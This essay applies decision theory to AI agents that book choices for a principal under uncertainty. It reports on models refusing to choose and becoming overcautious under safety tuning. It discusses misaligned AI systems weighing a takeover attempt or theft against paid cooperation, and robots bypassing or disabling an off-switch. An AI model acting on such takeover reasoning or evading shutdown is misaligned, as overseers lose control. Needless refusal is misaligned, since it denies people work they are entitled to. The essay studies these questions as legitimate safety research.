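The case of the injured acquaintance is weak evidence, since expected utility can favour the same choice. If no pain scores 0, mild pain −1, moderate pain −3 and intense pain −10, ice has the higher expected utility unless the probability of a spasm is above 0.75. So anyone who thinks intense pain is much worse than moderate pain will choose ice without any special attitude to risk.

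The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and Thoma points out that Buchak's 2017 statement of it doesn't explain the asymmetry between too much risk and too much caution. If p is 0.8, an agent following the cautious default chooses the lake. A principal who is neutral about risk would value the sea at 8 and the lake at 6, and she could fairly complain that the agent gave up 2 out of a caution she doesn't share. Buchak later suggested that choosing for someone under risk is like sharing out benefits among her possible future selves, with extra concern for the worst off. But *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* observes that this leaves a need to explain why the same reason wouldn't apply equally when the chooser knows her attitude, in which case the second premise requires him to use hers.

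A less extreme default is for the agent to assume that its principal avoids risk to the usual degree, since most people avoid it somewhat. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes an experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Subjects made ten choices between a lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in each lottery rose from one tenth in the first choice to certainty in the last. A risk-neutral subject chooses the first lottery four times and then switches to the second. Across the experiment's conditions, 56–81% of subjects avoided risk, 13–29% were neutral and 6–15% sought it. An agent that assumed moderate caution would be wrong about many people, but usually by less than one that assumed the most caution within reason.

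### From one person to many

Mogensen's own objections start with Buchak's extension of the default to groups, especially to future people, whose attitudes nobody can know. He asks what it would mean to respect the attitudes of several people at once. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both weight the chance of a better outcome by the square of its probability. They can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0.

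| | Total welfare | Sum of each person's risk-weighted welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 each for certain | 10 | 10 |
| Coin toss | 11 however the coin falls | 2 × 2.75 = 5.5 |

If the chooser adds up welfare first, no risk remains, because the total is certain to be 11. He tosses the coin, although both people would refuse the toss. If he respects their attitudes to risk, he works out what the toss is worth to each of them before adding, so he leaves things as they are. Mogensen argues that the reasons behind Buchak's rule support this second procedure, since the rule is meant to make a choice justifiable to each person. But this procedure sometimes selects an option that is certain to produce less total welfare, so nobody who judges acts only by how good their results are can accept it.

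The procedure also fails when a choice affects who will exist. A person who might never be born has no welfare in some possible outcomes, so her risk-weighted expected welfare is undefined. Mogensen tries calculating the value of each possible population separately and then applying the risk function to those values. In his example, this method lowers the value of a gamble from 6.67 to 4.55 when the only change is that one more person might exist and would have a life worth living. He knows of no principle that gives acceptable results here while still respecting the attitudes of a fixed group.

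This creates a problem for anyone who sets the default for an agent with thousands of users, but it doesn't count against using a cautious default for one existing principal.

### Whose proxy the agent is

Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks for whom such an agent makes its decisions, a question she calls the moral proxy problem. The agent may stand in for the individual user, who would otherwise have made the choice herself, or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents. As the user's proxy, it should reflect considered human judgement about her single choice, and that judgement is often cautious. For designers and regulators, each choice is one of many, and Thoma argues that the only reasonable policy is then to be neutral about risk, because this will almost certainly produce better results overall.

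For example, suppose a company's assistants make 100 holiday bookings, each with an independent 0.7 chance of being the right guess. Guessing gives 7 per booking on average, with only about a 1% chance that the average will fall below the lake's 6. Even if the company squared its probabilities over the whole batch, it would value guessing at about 6.7 per booking. A principal who squares her probabilities over her one holiday values the same guess at 4.9.

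But bad bookings even out only if the assistants' mistakes are independent. If every assistant runs on the same model and misreads a certain kind of customer in the same way, they will send all of those customers to the wrong place, however many bookings they make. A good average also doesn't help the person who spends her one free week of the year somewhere she hates.

Thoma gives two possible arguments for adopting the user's point of view. First, if users are the only people who can be held responsible for what an agent does, it seems unfair to blame them for choices that make sense only across thousands of cases. Second, where reasonable people disagree, companies and governments might do better to let each person decide than to impose one view. However, users may all benefit from a shared setting. For example, owners of self-driving cars might each choose a selfish setting even though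 all of them would prefer that everyone chose an altruistic one.

Clatterbuck and colleagues divide agents in a similar way, by the job they do for their user. A proxy agent represents the user, so it should act as she would and copy her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool only has to get good results, so its developers can set its attitude or offer a few versions. They model such tools on a menu of investment funds. In one broker's hypothetical figures for 1970–2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Investors can compare the portfolios and choose, but nobody offers them one made up entirely of shares.

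The holiday assistant doesn't fit clearly into either type. Clatterbuck and colleagues count personal assistants as representatives but not travel agents, so the right attitude to risk for the same booking would depend on whether the principal thinks she has hired a personal assistant or a travel agent. They don't count doctors as representatives either, whereas Makins thinks doctors should defer to patients on risk. His arguments from autonomy and welfare don't require the doctor to speak for the patient or appear in her place, so they would apply to a travel agent too.

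### Is a guess about her a risk she takes?

So far, the result of each gamble has depended on the person's own tastes. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma assumes that someone choosing for another person knows how that person values every outcome. The holiday assistant doesn't know this about its principal, and it is far from obvious that her attitude to risky outcomes should determine how the assistant handles its ignorance.

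Under expected utility the question made no difference, because the agent could average the two possible utility functions. Under Buchak's formula the order of the steps matters. If the agent averages first, B is worth 7. B's outcome is certain, so the risk function doesn't reduce its value, and the agent books the sea. If the agent instead applies the risk function to the two hypotheses about her preferences, B is worth 4.9 and it books the lake.

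The case against applying the principal's attitude to risk starts from what she would choose for herself. Suppose p is 0.7 only because seven in ten customers like the sea, and the agent, knowing nothing else about each customer, books the sea for everyone. A sea-lover is then certain to get 10 and a mountain-lover 0. However cautious they were, the sea-lover would have chosen the sea and the mountain-lover the mountains. The mountain-lover can therefore complain about the booking, but not on the ground that the agent took a gamble she would have refused. Neither customer would have picked the lake, so an agent that tries to approximate its principal's own decision, as Makins's autonomy argument recommends, has no reason to play safe here.

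Applying the risk function to the hypotheses also requires a comparison that expected utility doesn't. Suppose mountain-lovers are happier in general, so each holiday is worth 20 more to them than in the original table.

| Option | Worth, if she prefers B | Worth, if she prefers C | Expected utility at p = 0.7 | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 26 | 12 | 7.8 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 13 | 10.9 |
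| C | 0 | 30 | 9 | 2.7 |

Expected utility still favours B over A by 1. The risk-weighted agent, which booked the lake in the original case, now books the sea, because it gives extra weight to the worst results and these now all belong to the sea-lover. To apply a risk function, then, the agent must know whether a sea-lover at the lake is better or worse off than a mountain-lover by the sea, as well as how large their gains and losses are. The principal's choices reveal neither this comparison nor the right scale. Extending the idea of sharing benefits among possible selves to possible preferences would raise the same difficulty, because the agent must first decide which possible self is worse off.

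The case for applying her attitude is stronger when p comes from evidence about her. Suppose the agent starts with no idea whether she prefers the sea or the mountains, then reads her old messages, which point to the right answer 70% of the time, and books whatever they suggest. A sea-lover who knows this, but can't tell how the agent will read her messages, has a 0.7 chance of a holiday worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of one worth 0. A mountain-lover has the same chances. If they square their probabilities, each values the guess at 4.9 and would rather the agent always booked the lake. Each faces an ordinary gamble with her own holiday and evaluates it by her own standards. Adding 20 to all of the mountain-lover's payoffs doesn't change her preference, because she then compares 24.9 with 26.

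Her attitude also applies directly if she has never been to the sea or the mountains and doesn't know which she would like, because she then faces much the same gamble as the agent. She may also dislike having someone guess about her, even when the guess is right. If that dislike takes 2 off the value of the sea whether or not the guess is right, B has an expected utility of 5 at p = 0.7 and is worse than the lake even without a risk function. An agent that has already subtracted the dislike should not count it again by being more cautious.

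Her attitude to risk therefore seems relevant to the rule she would choose for the agent before knowing what it will conclude about her. Her attitude gives the agent much less guidance when p is only a fact about other customers. Caution may still be wise then, but the agent needs another reason, such as a lower payoff for a wrong guess or a concern for the customers it is bound to disappoint.

### What people and language models do

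People who choose for others don't seem to follow a single rule. A 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which Thoma cites in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, found that what people predict someone would choose is "relatively unrelated" to what they choose for that person. People are more cautious for others than for themselves in some contexts and more daring in others. These findings are hard to reconcile with a widespread habit of deferring to the other person's attitude to risk, though perhaps people should defer and fail to. Makins reports that in many studies doctors' clinical decisions varied with the doctors' own attitudes to risk.

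Language models are beginning to make such choices too. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through unpredictable wind, assigning a level of urgency to a patient, and investing a portfolio. Each model completed 100 trials of each task. Subjects rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories from cautious to aggressive. They compared decisions at the same rated danger to try to distinguish a model that misjudges a risk from one that is willing to take it.

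Five of the six models kept nearly the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33, which could easily be chance with six models, so the evidence for a stable attitude is weaker than the title suggests. The models also fell within a much narrower band than the people, who ranged from very cautious to very bold. Few models would share the attitude of a user at either end of the human range unless prompted to. The models rated the danger and made the decision themselves, so the study measured their own attitudes, not how well they could adopt a user's.

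*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test. A model chooses between a sure number of tokens, from 5 to 15, and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The sure amount at which it switches is its certainty equivalent, and a lower figure means more caution. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as neutral. In their wider set of tests, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol was surprisingly insensitive to the stakes and treated each choice as a matter of numbers.

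Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Opus 5 was also less steady in the token game, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as the more stable model. In their figures, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens across repeated runs, compared with 0.034 or less for the three other leading models.

The token game's instructions describe the model as the player, so these figures show how it chooses in that role, not on a user's behalf. Other parts of the benchmark vary whether a human user, another model or the model itself receives the payoff. Naming a user as the beneficiary doesn't reveal her attitude to risk, so a risk-neutral choice on her behalf could mean that the model failed to defer to her preferences or that it had no information about them.

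In the token game, the model knows the exact odds and prizes. In the tasks that Sun and colleagues used, the uncertainty is about wind, illness and markets. A model that is risk-neutral when offered an even chance of 20 tokens might still book the lakeside town when it can't tell whether its user likes the sea.

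## Decision rules and training that favour the safe option

An agent's designers may want it to choose the safe option even when a gamble has higher expected utility, because they distrust its estimate of p or could not accept the worst result. They can build this caution into the agent's decision rule or train the agent to be cautious.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Two well-known rules do not use probabilities. Under maximin, the agent chooses the option whose worst possible value is highest. In the holiday case, the lakeside town (A) is worth 6 at worst, while the sea (B) and the mountains (C) could each be worth 0, so the agent books A.

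An agent using minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret across the hypotheses is smallest. An option's regret under a hypothesis is the value of the best option under that hypothesis minus the option's own value.

| Option | Regret, if she prefers B | Regret, if she prefers C | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent again books A, whatever p is. This makes sense if the customer is new and the agent has no basis for estimating p, but it can be very wasteful otherwise. Suppose A, the lakeside town, is dreary and worth only 1 to either kind of principal, and p is 0.95. A's regret is now 9 under both hypotheses, which is still less than B's maximum regret of 10, so both rules still select A. B's expected value is 9.5, so the agent gives up 8.5 on average to avoid a 5% chance of leaving the principal 1 worse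 off than A would.

Maximin and minimax regret can also disagree. If every holiday is worth 20 more to a mountain-lover than in the original table, the sea is worth at least 10 to anyone, while the lake is worth only 6 to a sea-lover, so maximin selects the sea. Minimax regret still selects the lake, because adding 20 to every holiday leaves the regrets unchanged. If a mountain-lover's original payoffs are instead multiplied by ten, the largest regret rises to 40 for the lake and 100 for the sea but stays at 10 for the mountains. Minimax regret then selects the mountains, however unlikely it is that she prefers them, while maximin still selects the lake. So an agent that gives up probabilities still has to compare a sea-lover's utilities with a mountain-lover's.

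Under minimax regret, an option that the agent rejects can still change its choice. For example, a sailing cruise added to the original list might be worth 17 to a sea-lover and −20 to a mountain-lover, who would be seasick. The agent won't book the cruise, because its largest regret is 30. But the cruise raises a sea-lover's regret to 11 at the lake and 7 at the seaside hotel. The largest regret is now 11 for the lake (A) and 10 for the seaside hotel (B), so the agent switches from the safe option to a gamble.

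### A cautious rule that tosses a coin

Suppose the agent may also choose at random. If it tosses a fair coin between B and C, a principal of either kind has an even chance of getting 10 or 0, so her expected regret is 5. If the lakeside town is worth v to her, her regret from going there is 10 − v. The coin toss has the smaller regret whenever v is below 5, and adding some chance of the lake would increase the regret. At the original value of 6 the agent still books the lake, but at a value of 1 it tosses the coin. Maximin gives the same answer if it compares expected values under each hypothesis, because the toss is worth 5 to both kinds of principal.

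So a rule that designers might adopt to stop an agent from gambling on its principal's tastes can lead it to gamble on them by tossing a coin. At p = 0.95 the toss is a poor gamble, because it is worth 5 and booking the sea is worth 9.5.

Whether the toss counts as cautious depends on when the agent measures regret. Once the coin has landed, half of all principals are in the wrong place, with a regret of 10. A designer who cares about how bad one person's holiday can be should measure regret at that point, which removes the advantage of randomising and makes the lake the better choice again. A designer with thousands of customers, who mainly fears that p is wrong in the same direction for all of them, has a better reason to accept the toss, because it gives each kind of customer 5 on average, while the dreary lake gives everyone 1.

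### Inverse reward design

Both rules need a list of hypotheses about what the principal wants, and an agent that took every conceivable preference seriously would find something wrong with every option. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to work out which hypotheses deserve caution. In its example, the principal is an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep to dirt paths rather than grass. Alice never thinks of lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through lava.

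The robot instead treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about the one she intended. It assumes that she chose a function that would produce good behaviour in the places she had in mind. Formally,

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(λV),

where V is how well, by the intended reward, a robot following the stated reward would do in the training environment. The number λ measures how good a designer the robot takes her to be.

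The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the stated reward, a probability for each reward she might have intended. Her function is good evidence that she prefers dirt to grass, because the training environment has both and a different preference would have changed the robot's behaviour there. It is no evidence about lava, because the training environment has none, and a function that penalises lava heavily produces the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot therefore considers both equally likely. An exact calculation would require planning a route for every function she could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it, either by sampling a limited number of functions or by treating the stated reward as a set of demonstrations of good driving.

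The same reasoning applies to a travel assistant. Suppose its principal once told it to book the cheapest hotel, in a town where every hotel was clean. The assistant can infer little from that instruction about what she wants in a town where the cheapest hotel is filthy.

A robot that knows it is uncertain would still not be careful if it maximised expected reward, because it would only be acting on the average reward function. So it samples reward functions from its posterior and takes the route with the best worst-case result across the samples, a rule called maximin. It can pick the worst function once for the whole route or separately at each step. The stepwise version is more cautious and was much more reliable in the researchers' trials. They suspect this is because a small sample may include no single function that gives a low reward to every kind of terrain.

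Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their main experiment on small grid maps and counted how often the robot entered a lava square. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When each terrain had its own indicator, the robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava that the literal robot crossed. In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but in the test one sensor read some squares as the target and the other read them as grass. The literal robot sometimes headed for those squares, while the robot using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors agreed on.

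In harder versions, the robot observed 50 numerical features of each square instead of its terrain type. The method worked about as well when Alice's reward was a direct function of those features. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference, because it had to explain behaviour planned on the sorted squares using a reward that was a direct function of the raw features, and also work out how uncertain that reward was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the intended reward is at least roughly among the functions the robot considers, and they say the method can't be expected to do well otherwise. They add that such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect the posterior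 to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer next.

This is early work on toy maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on it and describes several cautious planning methods, all meant to favour actions whose reward varies little across the sampled reward functions. Much of the later work on caution is about language models, which have no explicit list of reward functions to sample from.

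### What counts as zero

A worst-case rule also needs a zero point. Inverse reward design learns how much better one route is than another. Adding a constant to every route's reward under one hypothesis leaves those differences unchanged, but it can change which route has the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if an encoding gives one action a value of zero under every hypothesis, the robot takes that action unless another is better under all of them. In the holiday case, the agent books whichever holiday it treats as zero.

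| What counts as zero | Worst value of A | Worst value of B | Worst value of C | Maximin selects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lake (A) | 0 | −6 | −6 | A |
| The sea (B) | −4 | 0 | −10 | B |
| The mountains (C) | −4 | −10 | 0 | C |
| The best option under each hypothesis | −4 | −10 | −10 | A |

The last row is minimax regret with the signs reversed. The objection that cautious rules merely protect the default is therefore a reasonable one. If her last holiday was in the mountains, an agent that uses maximin and measures every option against repeating that holiday will send her back to the mountains, even at p = 0.95.

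Designers can reply that some defaults are better than others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. The first gives the robot's starting position a value of zero, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The second sets the average result in training to zero, and the third compares each route with the others available. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation. Staying put suits a robot surrounded by lava much better than it suits a travel assistant, since a principal who asked for a holiday and gets none has lost something under every hypothesis about their preferences.

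### Pessimism with a cut-off

Worst-case reasoning can also paralyse an agent. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she has a horror of lakes, in which case A would be worth −50 to her and B and C would be worth 0. Maximin now rejects the lake because of a hypothesis that is almost certainly false. With enough such hypotheses, every option has a terrible worst case. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites experiments by Chris Gaskett in which an agent that maximised its worst-case return was so pessimistic that it did more harm than good.

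Their own agent ranks the models of the world it considers possible from most to least likely, keeps them in order until they cover more than a share β of its belief, and ignores the rest. Each model predicts rewards as well as events. The agent then follows the plan with the best worst-case result across the models it kept. In the holiday case with β = 0.9, it books the sea at p = 0.95, because the sea-lover hypothesis alone covers more than 90% of its belief. At p = 0.85 it keeps both hypotheses and books the lake. It would do so even if the lake were worth 1 and the sea had an expected value of 8.5, because payoffs don't affect the cut-off.

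The agent can also let a mentor, who may be a human, act in its place. It does so when its worst-case estimate is zero for every plan, or when a sampled guess at what the mentor would achieve exceeds that estimate by a random margin. This keeps the agent from freezing when it sees danger in every plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it calls on the mentor falls to zero.

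They also prove a safety guarantee. Take any event that has never happened, such as some disaster that nobody has thought to describe. The probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause it, over its whole lifetime, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the probability the agent gives the true model at the start. The proof imagines a twin of the true model that matches it exactly until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. The number c is the twin's starting probability divided by w. Until the event occurs, no evidence can tell the two models apart, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the twin in its set. It then expects nothing from any plan that causes the event, and it either chooses another plan or calls the mentor.

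The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If c·w is 0.001, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep the risk to 1%, and at that level the agent discards hardly any hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period of mentor-led actions at the start would make w larger. They also assume that the true model is on the agent's list, that real rewards never fall to zero, and that a computer with limited resources could recognise the event. Nobody could run the agent as defined except with a very simple set of models. The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a cautious assistant might never send its principal anywhere new unless the mentor did so first.

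### Training a model to avoid low scores

Developers of language models usually train them to maximise the average score that a model of human preferences gives their outputs. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) changes this target to take account of the spread of scores as well as the average. In tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models, the versions trained this way were better at avoiding toxic text when the prompt was toxic.

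*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the measure behind this method conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the sea at p = 0.7, the worst half of cases combines a 0.3 probability of a value of 0 with a 0.2 probability of a value of 10. The average is 4, so an agent using this measure would book the lake. The paper reports training a single model to work at many levels of caution and testing it at levels it was not trained on. Such a model would let a developer adjust the level of caution later.

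In both cases, the training takes the scores as given and makes the model cautious about the risk of producing a low-scoring output. A model that has learned the wrong idea of what its principal likes would therefore avoid outputs that score badly by the wrong standard.

### Risk-averse with its own money

In a separate line of work in 2026, researchers train models to be risk-averse about resources the models control, such as money and computing power. Its purpose has little to do with uncertainty about a principal's preferences. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, considers the possibility that an AI system turns out to have goals its developers never intended. If the system valued every extra unit of resources equally and thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe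 to keep it from trying, whereas a sufficiently risk-averse system would accept far less.

In Thornley and MacAskill's running example, a system has the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. It would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of everything, so its developers could pay it to cooperate. It is cautious only because each extra dollar matters less to it than the last, not because it has a separate risk function.

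In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried to give language models this attitude by training them to act like a described character. They wrote short first-person "constitutions" stating that money and computing power have steeply diminishing value for the speaker. One copy of the model had the constitution in its prompt, and another was trained to respond as the first did without seeing the text. The training used 960 open-ended situations, none of which resembled the test. The researchers wanted the model to be cautious enough to take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100, but not so cautious that it would take a certain $5 over a 75% chance of $600.

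After training, the two Gemma models performed nearly as well as their teachers, while the two Qwen models improved much less. But when the questions were in a new format, the best-trained version of each Qwen model chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked examples in the original format. On Gemma, the simpler methods that used worked examples did as well or better. Constitutions that described what the model is like worked better than ones that gave instructions for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

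As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. It also made the larger Gemma model too cautious in every test that used gambles close to its point of indifference, although its constitution probably described it as "risk-averse, not timid", as the published sample does.

Earlier researchers struggled to make risk aversion hold when the stakes were much higher than in training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on prizes of up to $100 and tested them on astronomically large ones. Their best methods raised one small model's rate of choosing the safer option from about 2% to about 70%, which is still far too low for a safeguard.

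This training should make little difference to the holiday assistant. Its own wealth is the same whether it books the lake or the sea, so caution about that wealth gives it no reason to prefer either. Forethought's proposal depends on this caution not extending to the decisions the AI makes for users, because many users will want risk-neutral decisions about their own money. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying the AI in a way that rewards such decisions, as hedge funds do with traders who are cautious about their personal savings. But in Dhoot and colleagues' tests, the learned caution carried over weakly to choices about money for a user.

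### What caution costs

Training for good behaviour may unintentionally make models cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest systematically increased their risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2–8% fall in its appetite for risk. The caution persisted under prompts meant to counter it and also affected the models' economic forecasts. The researchers accept that the tuning makes models safer but warn that it can discourage them from taking worthwhile risks.

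Some newer models are more careful with other people's stakes than with their own. In one version of the token game, Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose for a human by estimating what that person would prefer. Claude Opus 5 switched to the sure amount at 7.98 tokens when choosing for a human and 9.10 when choosing for itself, and Kimi K3 switched at 7.76 and 9.60. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in both cases. The models knew nothing specific about the person, so the more cautious ones were applying a general default. That default is mild, since Buchak's suggested limit for reasonable caution would put the switch at about 3.3 tokens.

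A cautious choice needn't reflect a special attitude to risk. When Mikaelson and colleagues had Opus 5 manage a teachers' pension fund, it preferred a certain return of 6% a year to an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. It explained that pensions are fixed promises, so a shortfall would hurt the teachers more than a surplus would help them. If that is right, the certain return has the higher expected utility. Opus 5 added that it would rather have split the money between funds, which the test didn't allow. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the explanation may not describe how the model reached its choice.

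The more serious problem is that an option can look safe without being acceptable to everyone. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue this about health advice in *Position*. Suggesting that someone see a doctor just in case is harmless for most people, but for someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder or severe health anxiety, it can encourage compulsive checking and lead to needless tests or visits. An assistant that doesn't know which kind of person is asking therefore has no safe option in the sense used here, because giving the cautious answer is a gamble that the user is like most people.

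Guo and colleagues' evidence is thin. In August 2025 they put 21 questions to three chatbots, based on the worries of two authors who have or have had the disorder. One of those authors labelled the answers, and a second rater who checked ten of them agreed only moderately. They also did not test for too little caution. A chatbot that reassures more people might do well on their questions and still miss a real emergency, and a developer could reasonably reply that one such failure is worse than many needless visits. That reply depends on how often each mistake occurs and how much harm it does, which maximin and minimax regret leave out or only partly use.

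Too much caution can defeat the purpose developers want it for. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an AI system far more risk-averse than their example would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. They therefore recommend moderate risk aversion, although their deals would work over a wide range of risk aversion levels. Mikaelson and colleagues fear a different danger, that the newest models may be moving towards the extremes of rigid risk neutrality and constant refusal.

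## Asking or deferring instead of choosing

An agent that books the lakeside town (A) out of caution or gambles on the sea (B) decides without consulting its principal, who knows the answer. Suppose the agent can also ask her, and she answers truthfully. The time and annoyance of being asked lower her payoff by c. The agent then books her favourite holiday, so asking is worth 10 − c whatever p is.

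For p of at least 0.5, the agent's best choice without asking is worth 6 or 10p, whichever is larger. Asking is therefore better when

c < 10 − max(6, 10p).

| p | Best choice without asking | Its expected utility | Asking pays if c is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | A | 6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | B | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | B | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | B | 9.9 | 0.1 |

If c is below 4, the agent never books the lake, because asking is worth more than the lake's 6. It gambles on the sea only when p is above 1 − c/10, so when c is 1, being able to ask raises the threshold for gambling from 0.6 to 0.9. Asking is less useful when the safe option is very good. If the lake were worth 9 to everyone, the agent should not ask when c is above 1, however unsure it was.

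### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the amount by which an answer raises the expected utility of a decision, before subtracting the cost of getting it. In the holiday case it is 3 at p = 0.7. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it is never negative. The philosopher Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the theorem in roughly this form, where E stands for each answer the agent might get and f for each option it might choose:

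Σ_E P(E) max_f EU(f | E) ≥ max_f EU(f).

The left side is the expected utility of deciding after the answer, and the right side is that of deciding now. An agent could always ignore the answer, which would make the two sides equal. Changing its choice after some answers can only help. If no answer would change its choice, the information is worth nothing.

The theorem also covers unreliable answers. Suppose the agent consults a friend of the principal who is right about her preferences 70% of the time. At p = 0.7, if the friend says the principal prefers the sea, the probability that she does rises to about 0.84 and the agent books the sea. If the friend says she prefers the mountains, that probability falls to 0.5 and the agent books the lake. Consulting the friend raises the agent's expected utility by 0.42, from 7 to 7.42.

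Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that learning is free and changes neither the agent's options nor its utilities. Neth observes that asking the principal a question may violate the last condition, because hearing a proposal can change what she wants.

### The off-switch game

Often the principal has only a veto. She sees what the agent intends and can stop it, but she does not tell it what else to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this case in *The Off-Switch Game*, where a robot has three possible moves:

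1. It can carry out an action at once, bypassing the human.
2. It can tell her what it would like to do and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. It can switch itself off.

The action is worth U to her and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each value U might have. The robot's payoff is the same as hers. Write π(U) for the probability that she lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is then

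Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}.

The first term is the expected result of waiting, and the second is the expected result of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better.

Theorem 1 concerns a rational human, who allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Δ is then the smaller of the expected gain from the good actions she would allow and the expected loss from the bad ones she would stop. Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never does worse by waiting. If it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, it does strictly better by waiting.

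In the holiday case, suppose the action is booking the sea and she gets the lake if she refuses. Relative to the lake, the sea is worth 4 to a sea-lover and −6 to a mountain-lover. At p = 0.7, booking at once gives 1 on average. Waiting gives 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so Δ is 1.8. An open question is worth more, at 3, because a mountain-lover who answers it gets the mountains instead of the lake.

The incentive shrinks as the robot grows more confident. Neth takes an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice or propose it to her first. If Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking at once is worth 10 and proposing it is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5, so Rob still prefers to wait,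 but only slightly.

### Why a random veto is no reason to wait

The theorem depends on a connection between her veto and her interests. Suppose the robot thinks she allows the action with a fixed probability q, whether or not it serves her interests. Waiting is then worth q × E[U], which lies between the value of acting and the value of switching off, so it cannot exceed the better of the two. If a coin toss decided whether the agent could book the sea, waiting would be worth 0.5 at p = 0.7, compared with 1 for booking at once.

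In earlier work, Nate Soares and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would let people switch it off. At best, they could make the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person's refusal to let it act is evidence that the action would have been bad.

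A robot that is certain of U gains nothing from such evidence. By Corollary 1, waiting is optimal for it only if the human is rational, and even then waiting only ties with the best alternative. If U is known and positive, Δ is −U(1 − π), the loss from good actions that she mistakenly stops. If U is known and negative, Δ is πU, the loss from bad actions that she mistakenly allows. The paper swaps these two cases, but the versions given here follow from its definition of Δ. An agent that is certain its principal loves the sea, and that she mistakenly refuses 5% of good proposals, loses 0.2 by waiting.

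Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her decisions approach coin tosses. For the holiday case at p = 0.7, this gives:

| β | A sea-lover refuses the sea | A mountain-lover accepts it | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
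| 0 | never | never | 1.8 |
| 2 | 12% of the time | 5% of the time | 1.4 |
| 20 | 45% of the time | 43% of the time | −0.2 |

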